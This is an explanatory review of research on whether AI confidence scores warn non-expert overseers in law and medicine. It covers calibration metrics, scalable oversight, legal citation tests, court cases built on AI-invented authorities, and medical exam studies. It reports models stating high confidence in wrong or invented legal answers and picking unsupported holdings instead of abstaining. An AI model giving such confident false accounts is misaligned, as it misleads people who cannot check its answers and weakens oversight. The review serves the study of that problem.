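# AI confidence in specialist fields: how well it warns overseers who cannot check the answers

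## What a confidence score must do when the overseer cannot check the answer

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an AI system's answer is to be right. People who can check the answer themselves have little need of one. But suppose the manager of a small housing charity with no lawyer on staff asks an AI system whether a landlord's notice to a tenant is valid. The system returns a fluent page of reasoning that cites two statutes. The manager can act on it or pay a solicitor to read it first. The prose doesn't help with that choice, because a wrong answer would read just as well. A reliable confidence score would help, because the manager could then pay for review of only the doubtful answers.

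A fair amount of research now bears on whether such scores are any good in law, medicine and advanced science. Understanding it takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### The overseer's position

The overseer is whoever must decide whether to accept the answer, here the charity manager. Researchers treat the manager's problem as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that keeps working after models reach human-level performance. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean just handling a large number of outputs, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains.

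Much of this work concerns training, where models learn from human judgements. The charity manager is using a finished model and only has to decide whether to believe it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts with a user in the same position, who receives an argument they could not have produced and cannot tell from reading it whether to accept its claim.

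Bowman and colleagues put people in this position using a design called sandwiching, which takes a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and experts take no part until they grade the results. The paper gives the example of non-clinicians seeking medical advice from a model that has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with plenty of debunked research. The experiment itself used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional subjects, and existing answer keys in place of experts.

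Participants scored 57% alone and 75% when they could chat with the model. But on questions where their combined vote reached 99%, the top of the confidence scale, the group was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident, because they knew too little to check them. Unlike a lawyer, who might notice that a statute was repealed last year, the charity manager has only the tone of the answer and whatever warning comes with it.

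The law increasingly assumes that someone can notice when an AI system is wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that overseers can intervene only if they recognise when they need to, and list communicating uncertainty among the things effective oversight may require.

### Where the number comes from

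The oldest source of a confidence score is the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. On a multiple-choice question, the score is simply the probability of the chosen letter, such as "B". But two wordings of the same correct answer split the probability between them, and many users never see these numbers. *VERDI* (2026), a paper on models that grade other outputs, notes that GPT-5.4-mini supplies no token probabilities.

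Anyone can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the same answer comes back. This needs no special access, only more computing time, but it can miss errors that the model repeats. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 99 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors, and the same happened on two of them.

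An overseer can also ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence is the measure most overseers will see, and it depends partly on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but left the answers unchanged, stated confidence crossed 80% for between 4% and 9% of answers.

These sources can disagree about the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. So a finding that a model is well calibrated means little unless the reader knows which of these the researchers measured.

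### Two ways for a score to be good

A score can be good in two ways, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from running them together.

Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. A model can have either without the other. Suppose three models give identical answers to ten questions, six right and four wrong, and differ only in their confidence scores.

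| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
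| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A gave five answers at 80% confidence and got four right, then five at 40% and got two right, so both gaps are zero and so is its ECE. Model B's gaps are 0.15 in the first group (95% confidence, 80% accuracy) and 0.45 in the second (85% confidence, 40% accuracy), which average to an ECE of 0.30. Model C had 60% confidence in every answer and got 60% of them right, so its ECE is also zero.

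AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Model B ranks the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.71. Model C gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

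The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why model A beats the other two models. But a bad score does not show whether calibration or discrimination is missing.

Model C is perfectly calibrated but useless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting its average accuracy. They also call AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't account for what the numbers mean. That is right for some overseers, but for others AUROC is the more useful measure.

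### Two hundred reviews for a thousand answers

Suppose an institution has 1,000 AI answers, of which 200 are wrong, but nobody knows which. It can pay experts to review only 200 of them, and we assume for now that the experts fix every error they see. If the confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, the experts can review the 200 lowest-scoring answers and catch all the errors. If the score is useless, they can do no better than pick answers at random. About one in five of those will be wrong, so they will catch about 40 errors.

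Real scores fall in between. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 puts about 85 errors among the 200 lowest scores, and an AUROC of 0.956 puts nearly 160 there. Meyer and colleagues measured 0.956 for DeepSeek's stated confidence on trivia, though the sample contained only nine errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured 0.73 for a Claude Sonnet model and 0.68 for a Gemini model on 3,957 oversight tasks that included deception and unsafe actions by AI agents.

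Suppose a model makes 200 errors and ranks its answers well, but inflates its scores so that none falls below 85%. An institution that reviews the 200 lowest-scored answers is unaffected, because the order has not changed. But an institution that reviews only answers scored under 80% sends nothing to its experts and lets all 200 errors through.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model split questions into subtasks and flagged a subtask for human attention whenever the model's confidence fell below 0.8. Humans received 0.5% of the subtasks on one reading-comprehension test and 48.6% on a test of factual search. Variation that large would make it hard to plan staff numbers.

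Institutions with a queue of answers to review can often rely on discrimination alone, but people who ask one question at a time need calibration. The charity manager has only one answer, so there is no lowest 200 to pick out for review. If a mistake would cost £10,000 and the solicitor charges £500, review is worth paying for whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%, and the manager needs an accurate probability to work that out. If the AI reports 97% confidence when the true chance of being correct is 80%, a manager who trusts it saves £500 and takes on an expected loss of £2,000.

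In the study by Jain and colleagues, triage raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by handing an AI fact-checker's low-confidence items to people. The AI rated 1,918 sentences, and its confidence was the share of its repeated samples that agreed. People rated the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. By these figures, about 15% of the sentences held nearly half of the AI's errors. *VERDI* reports better results on three grading questions, where flagging 17% to 23% of a model's verdicts for review caught 71% to 88% of its mistakes.

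Xu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Across 952 test questions, routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. One reason was that confidence was much the same on right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks the AUROC was about 0.5. Rescaling the scores had cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.048, but that kind of rescaling does not change how the scores rank the answers. The other reason was that the reviewers were lay people whose accuracy was 19 points below the model's. They were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and even a perfect warning does not help when the reviewer cannot give a better answer.

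Pooled results can mislead anyone comparing fields. Shi and colleagues also rescaled their scores, and the ECE fell across the pooled tasks but stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when tasks are pooled, so a model may look well calibrated overall but be poorly calibrated on each task. Pooling can also raise AUROC, because a score can do well just by separating easy topics from hard ones, which doesn't help a cardiology department that asks only about cardiology.

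### The early optimism

Early results gave some reason for optimism. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with size. The team then had models propose answers and estimate the probability that each was true, a measure they called P(True). Answers that a model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

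"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, a score it called P(IK), for "I know". With training only on trivia, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606, not far above chance, on completing passages of text. The scores were also less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because they were too low. Underconfidence does an overseer less harm than overconfidence, because it wastes reviews but lets few errors through.

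*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that replacing one of the answer options with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose it too rarely. Models given further training on human preferences, the step that turns a raw model into an assistant, looked badly miscalibrated, although a single adjustment to their probabilities fixed most of the problem on the three tests where it was tried. The paper's other encouraging results come from raw models, which almost no overseers will use.

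Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks of BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. This is evidence against the view that a model's confidence becomes unreliable whenever the material is hard.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report included calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. The evidence on specialist fields therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, who work one field at a time with whatever access they can get.

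### What makes a question "specialist"

That word can mean three different things: the question is hard for the model, it concerns something rare in the text the model learned from, or the overseer has no way to check the answer. The charity manager cares whether the answer can be checked, but most experiments measure how hard the question is for the model.

A rare fact can still be easy to check. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18%, which is appropriately low for such an obscure fact. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt. Anyone who can read could confirm the answer in a minute.

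GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access, where guessing would give 25%. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after setting aside questions they later recognised as flawed. An overseer who isn't a chemist therefore cannot make up for the missing expertise by spending more time checking a chemistry answer.

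How hard a question is for the model varies independently of how hard the answer is for the overseer to check. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, at its release. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the newer GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% on a sample from it, and lay people voting as a group scored 44.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, the same model scored 19.3% and the lay group 12.5%. Both tests are too hard for lay people, but only Humanity's Last Exam was very hard for GPT-5-mini. Each new release makes more questions easy for the model, but no easier for the overseer to check.

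Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a confidence score tracks the model's own knowledge or just how hard a question looks in general, using two models of equal size trained on different text. On questions that only one of the models could answer, that model's confidence score, P(IK), averaged about 46% to 48%, compared with roughly 41% for the model that got them wrong. The scores do differ, but only slightly, and most of the score seems to reflect difficulty that both models shared. Such a score is unlikely to warn an overseer about a hard question that looks routine.

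### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The hypothesis under test is that confidence scores fail where overseers need them, in specialist fields and on answers they cannot check. Numbers that seem to support it are easy to find, because calibration error can rise simply because the questions are harder. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on questions it gets right 85% of the time and 0.60 on questions it gets right 30% of the time, though it behaves the same way on both. Any hard test will make such a model look worse, whether the subject is tax law or crossword clues. Psychologists have long known a human version of this, called the hard–easy effect.

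The hypothesis holds in a strong form only if confidence is less well calibrated in the specialist field than on general questions that are equally hard for the model. If calibration is the same on matched questions, the cause is difficulty rather than the field. It would also count against the hypothesis if a better answer key removed the problem. Meyer and colleagues found one trivia key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the model's correct answer of eight was scored as a confident error. Trivia keys are easier to audit than a key to a disputed point of medicine, and the GPQA experts' second thoughts about questions in their own field suggest that much apparent overconfidence could come from errors in the key.

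If the test's format is to blame instead, changing the format should change the result, as it did with "none of the above". If training is to blame, differently trained models should behave differently on the same specialist questions. A model may also give scores that are too high throughout a field while still ranking its answers well. That would be a failure for the charity manager, who has a single letter from a landlord, but would hardly matter to an insurer who can sort a thousand answers by score.

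## Law: changed statutes and missing authorities

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question in law, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all now obsolete, on randomly chosen US federal cases. The fourteen tasks ranged from saying whether a case exists and who wrote the opinion to stating the legal principle it established. On the tasks that the team could check against legal databases, GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

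Token probabilities were unavailable for three of the four models, so the team measured confidence as the share of ten further answers that matched the model's most likely one. All four models were overconfident. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, so GPT-4, the most accurate model, was only the third best calibrated.

Dahl and colleagues report that calibration was worse on complex tasks and on cases from lower courts, but their detailed results for GPT-4 are less clear. Worse calibration on lower-court cases would support the hypothesis, because most people's legal problems never reach the Supreme Court. When the prompt included worked examples, however, GPT-4's calibration error (ECE) on naming an opinion's author was 0.454 for the Supreme Court, 0.357 for the appeals courts and 0.320 for the district courts. It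 also fell from higher courts to lower ones on citations and on whether a case exists. It rose only on the question of which court had decided the case, and for Supreme Court cases the answer is clear from the citation. GPT-4's calibration wasn't consistently worse on complex tasks either. Its ECE was 0.319 on whether two cases agree, which they class as complex, and higher on authorship, which they class as simple.

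One encouraging authorship result is that GPT-4's confidence, though far too high throughout, fell as the cases became more obscure. GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court cases and 96% of appeals court cases. Because its calibration errors all ran towards overconfidence, adding accuracy to expected calibration error (ECE) gives a rough average confidence of about 65% for the Supreme Court and 40% for the appeals courts. Confidence therefore dropped by roughly 25 percentage points, while accuracy dropped by 16.

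PaLM 2 got 99.9% of district court citations wrong, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on them was only 0.001. Its repeated answers almost never matched, so its confidence scores were close to zero, and anyone who saw them would have known to ignore every citation. Rescaling the confidence scores afterwards cut ECE to 0.033 for GPT-4 and 0.035 for Llama 2, but for Llama 2 it did so only by pushing all confidence below 30%.

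### When the right authority is missing

Those questions tested memory, but lawyers more often need to know whether a particular case supports a passage they already have. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when none of the cases offered supports the passage.

When a US court cites an earlier case, it often adds a short note in parentheses stating the holding, which is what the earlier court decided. In each question of CaseHOLD, a dataset from 2021, this note is blanked out and the task is to pick the missing holding from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other cases. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 test items. In 1,670 of them, Demir also replaced the right holding with one from another case, so that "none of these" became the correct answer. The replacements resembled the missing holding about as closely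 as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options do.

Demir gave the test to six models that generate text and four decision models, which return only a probability for each option. Developers train decision models to make those probabilities match outcomes.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
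| Gemini 3.8 Flash | text | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | text | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | text | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | text | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | text | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | text | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
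| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |

Five of the six text models picked a holding more than half the time when every holding was wrong. In the main test they gave only an answer, but in a pilot on 1,000 items Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 in those picks. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. A charity manager who saw 91% beside a citation would probably not pay a solicitor to check it.

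In the pilot, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was much too high but still helped identify which answers to doubt. When Demir treated every answer with stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the level that a decision model's veto achieved. Finding that cut-off requires a set of questions with known answers, which the charity manager doesn't have.

Gemini could answer these legal questions when the right holding was on the list, choosing it 88.2% of the time. The material was also familiar. Gemini found the holding 74.4% of the time when shown only a case's citation and the five options, where guessing would give 20%. Replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered each of the ten models' accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.7 points. The models had trouble when none of the listed holdings was right. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same tendency to avoid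 "none of the above" on general questions in 2022, and Demir cites similar trouble with medical questions. The experiment had no matched set of non-legal questions, so it can't show whether the problem is worse in law.

Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways on 10,000 items. The version trained to imitate Jev's probabilities reached 63.8% accuracy on the test with the sixth option and picked a holding in 31.2% of the items that had no right one. The version trained on the correct answers reached 74.9% accuracy but picked a holding in 38.1% of those items. A buyer comparing the two on accuracy would choose the one more likely to cite a case that doesn't apply. The more accurate version was also better at separating items that had a right holding from those that didn't, so a stricter cut-off could have made it the safer model. Demir ran each kind of training only once.

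All six text models were small or cheap, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. They could reply only with an option's letter. A stronger model allowed to reason more might abstain more often, but Demir cites earlier work on twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The results are good evidence about the inexpensive models that a firm might run over thousands of citations, but weak evidence about the best models available.

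### The price of caution

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also abstained on 26.2% of the items where the right holding was on the list. About 955 of its abstentions were unnecessary and about 1,167 were justified, so 45% of its abstentions were false alarms, compared with about 13% of Gemini's.

In practice the share of false alarms could be much higher. Demir removed the right holding from 31% of the items, but real searches may fail less often. If the right authority were missing in one search in twenty, nearly nine in ten of Jev's abstentions would be false alarms, and an overseer would soon stop reading them.

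A decision model has the advantage that its user can move the threshold. Demir used AUROC to measure how well the probability of "none of these" separated items without a right holding from items with one, and the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. Jev scored 0.784 and pplx-decider 0.887, although pplx-decider's own answers included far more wrong picks. Jev's caution therefore comes more from its threshold than from any special skill at spotting a missing authority. Gemini did better than either. When pplx-decider's threshold was set to produce as many unnecessary abstentions as Gemini made, it recognised 57.7% of the items with no right holding, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

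Demir got the best result by accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same option, and sending the rest to a person. Per 1,000 questions, wrong citations fell from 184 to 94, while unnecessary reviews rose from 30 to 127. That is about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided. Running the second model added only about 1% to the computing bill.

The 127 reviews understate the reviewer's workload because they include only false alarms. Demir counts an item with no right holding as correct if the system flags it. By the same figures, at least another 220 questions per 1,000 would come back without a citation because there was no right one to give, and somebody would have to look for one elsewhere.

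Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir found that when it is five times as bad, for every pair of models tested, some combination of the two beats either alone. When it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. The charity manager faces a £10,000 loss or a £500 solicitor's bill, a ratio of twenty, so the solicitor would read most of the answers.

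### When the statute changes

Legal authority can be outdated as well as missing. After a statute changes, a model may have read decades of judgments applying the old rule and very few applying the new one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested this with Indian contract law. Judges used to have discretion over whether to order specific performance, which means carrying out a contract instead of paying damages. A 2018 amendment made it the default, with exceptions.

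The team wrote 60 short cases, 50 on established doctrine and ten meant to test the amended law. In early 2026 they gave the cases to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI through WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. ChatGPT scored 92% on the established cases and 70% on the amended-law cases, Perplexity 80% and 60%, and Meta AI 72% and 50%. Even with web search, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for putting a breach right in a case where the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

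John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweighed the new statute, though they acknowledge that their test can't establish this. The scores don't strongly support the explanation. Only ten cases tested the amended law, so one answer moves the score by ten points, and the team labels one of the ten a control. Accuracy also fell gradually across the whole test, with ChatGPT scoring 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 7 on the six groups of ten. Each system got only one fewer case right on the amended law than on damages and contract terms, where the law was established.

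The systems rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Over all 60 cases, ChatGPT averaged 9.4, Meta AI 9.1 and Perplexity 8.8. The paper gives no separate average for the ten cases on amended law, so readers cannot test the hypothesis by checking whether the systems became less sure when the law had changed.

The paper does count the errors made with a confidence of 9 or 10. All 19 of Meta AI's errors were in that range, so a user watching for a lower score would have had no warning of any of them. Nine of Perplexity's 14 errors and four of ChatGPT's seven were also in that range. The three errors that ChatGPT rated lower hint at some ability to tell good answers from bad, but seven errors are far too few to measure it.

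The prompt probably raised the systems' confidence, and John and colleagues concede that it may have. It told each system to act as a senior jurist, equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court, and to provide "a definitive verdict". In one case, the question was whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it doesn't, then recalled that ruling in late 2024, so the correct answer was that the law is unsettled. Meta AI treated the point as settled and gave its confidence as 10 out of 10. That is a bad answer, but the prompt's demand for a definitive verdict conflicted directly with the correct one. Running the same cases with a prompt that allowed "the law is unclear" would be a much better test.

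### Why legal answers are hard to score

A calibration study needs an answer key, which is often hard to write for legal questions. The same landlord's notice may be valid in England but invalid in Scotland. An answer that was right three years ago may be wrong now because the law has changed. Sometimes no court has decided the point, so the best available answer is a well-argued "it depends", which a multiple-choice test can't credit unless it includes that option.

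In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024. The tools retrieve legal documents before they write, which the vendors had promoted as a way to prevent invented law. On just over 200 questions, the tools gave false or falsely sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. One answer from Lexis+ AI set out the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a real case that had not been overturned, so a reader who checked only the link would have found nothing wrong.

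Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand. To test their reliability, they had another grader independently label 48 of the answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. The labels matched on 41 of them (85.4%). That is respectable for work of this kind, but it limits what a calibration study can measure. If trained graders disagree about one answer in seven, a gap of a few percentage points between a model's confidence and its accuracy could come from the grading.

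The study didn't measure confidence, and its comparison with GPT-4 couldn't have shown much about how that model expresses doubt, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction made the comparison with the legal tools fairer, but it also discouraged the hedging that an overseer would want to see.

CaseHOLD avoids disputes between graders because its answer key is whatever the citing court wrote. This makes its question narrower, because the key records only how one court described an earlier case, and courts can describe a case badly. Demir's test also covers only one kind of missing authority. It does not cover cases that were overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or never existed.

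### Who failed to check

The best-known record of these errors in court is a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where the use of AI was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The database held 1,398 cases in May 2026, and Demir found 2,203 there on October 19, of which 1,264 dated from 2026.

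Part of that growth comes from better searching, since Demir's figures leave 939 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government reported at the end of 2025. The total isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Some attributions to AI are also uncertain. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a different tracker that listed a Nebraska case as an AI incident, although the lawyer denied using AI for the passage and the court never established where the two fictitious citations came from.

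According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They are in much the same position as the charity manager. But many of the other cases involve people who had the training to check the AI's work and didn't. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin also lists a Georgia murder appeal in which both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on such material, and a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because it rested on authorities that didn't exist.

 

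The same thing happened in England, where two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing a non-existent case "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Charlotin's entries also name the specialist products LexisNexis and CoCounsel, and Demir cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

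These cases can't show that confidence scores failed, because the records don't show whether the systems reported any confidence, or how much. They do show that people who can check an answer don't always do so. Experience with invented citations may make people check more. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had met several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. But self-ratings can be unreliable, and the difference may partly arise because careful checkers find more fakes.

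An invented case is easy to catch because anyone can search for it in a free database of court records. It is much harder to catch a real case cited for something it doesn't support, because someone has to read and understand the opinion. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, a filing cited a real authority in this way.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware legal-fee dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that only checks whether a case exists would have passed the corrected brief.

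## Medicine: confidence on specialist examination questions

Medical examinations come with official answer keys, so researchers avoid most of the scoring problems they face in law. They can give a model hundreds of questions at each level of difficulty and check whether its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this and reported the result that best fits the hypothesis.

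One study examined software that looks things up only when a model seems unsure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from memory. The software then measures confidence by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. If the margin reaches a threshold, the software keeps the answer. Otherwise it searches a collection of documents, adds the five closest matches to the prompt and has the model answer again. In effect, the software makes the overseer's decision about whether to accept an answer or have more work done on it.

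The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, on 500 questions from each of three tests. MedQA has four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. The health and biology part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has questions with three to ten options. MedXpertQA has ten-option questions intended to be at specialist level.

| Test | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy when always looking up | AUROC of the margin |
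|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The margin separated correct answers from incorrect ones well on the two tests where looking things up made little difference to accuracy. On MedXpertQA, where looking things up raised accuracy by 11.2 points, the margin was no better than chance. The researchers call confidence on the easier tests "well calibrated", but AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and they report no calibration error for any test.

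All 10,000 documents came from MedQA's training set rather than from medical journals. She and colleagues chose this set partly to see what happens when the documents don't match the questions. But MedQA and MedXpertQA both draw on the US licensing exam, so the search may sometimes have found a question very similar to the one being asked, and the researchers didn't check for this.

Poor confidence also harmed this system less than the paper's title suggests. Looking everything up corrected 66 answers on MedXpertQA and made 13 right answers wrong. (That is a net gain of 10.6 points, so the paper's figures don't quite agree.) A perfect confidence score could have prevented those 13 errors, but this would have added less than three points. Poor confidence would do much more harm to someone deciding which answers to believe, because the score doesn't help them find the 74 right answers among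 the 500.

### Five signals and the attempts to correct them

She and colleagues tried five confidence signals on MedXpertQA. Three come from the same token probabilities: the probability of the most likely option, the margin, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. The fourth is how often five more answers agree with the model's main answer. The fifth is the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's AUROCs for the same signal differ between tables, apparently because the samples differ.

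| Signal on MedXpertQA | 500 questions | 200 questions | Sample size not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | | 0.394 | 0.46 |
| Margin | 0.506 | 0.391 | 0.45 |
| Entropy | | 0.390 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among samples | | 0.522 | |
| Stated confidence | | 0.391 | |

She and colleagues read the values near 0.39 as a sign that higher confidence goes with wrong answers, but the sample is too small to show that. At 15% accuracy, 200 questions contain only about 30 right answers, and an uninformative signal would score between 0.39 and 0.61 in 19 out of 20 such tests. For 500 questions the range is about 0.43 to 0.57. All the values in the table are therefore compatible with an uninformative signal. The first three are also nearly the same measurement made three ways.

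Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree doesn't catch mistakes the model repeats, as was also the case on trivia. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each question from a small model, Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, they agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Being right 21% of the time is still better than guessing among ten options, so agreement was somewhat informative, but it was too unreliable for clinical use.

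Reasoning may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models, changing nothing else. On general MMLU-Pro questions, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 59% of the time with reasoning off and 77% of the time with it on.

She and colleagues then tried to repair the margin. They count five correction strategies, although their results list four next to the uncorrected score:

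- Inverting the margin, so that low confidence counts as high, gave an AUROC of 0.494. Inversion helps only when a score is reliably backwards.
- Replacing the margin with its rank and stretching the ranks gave 0.506, exactly as before, because it leaves the answers in the same order.
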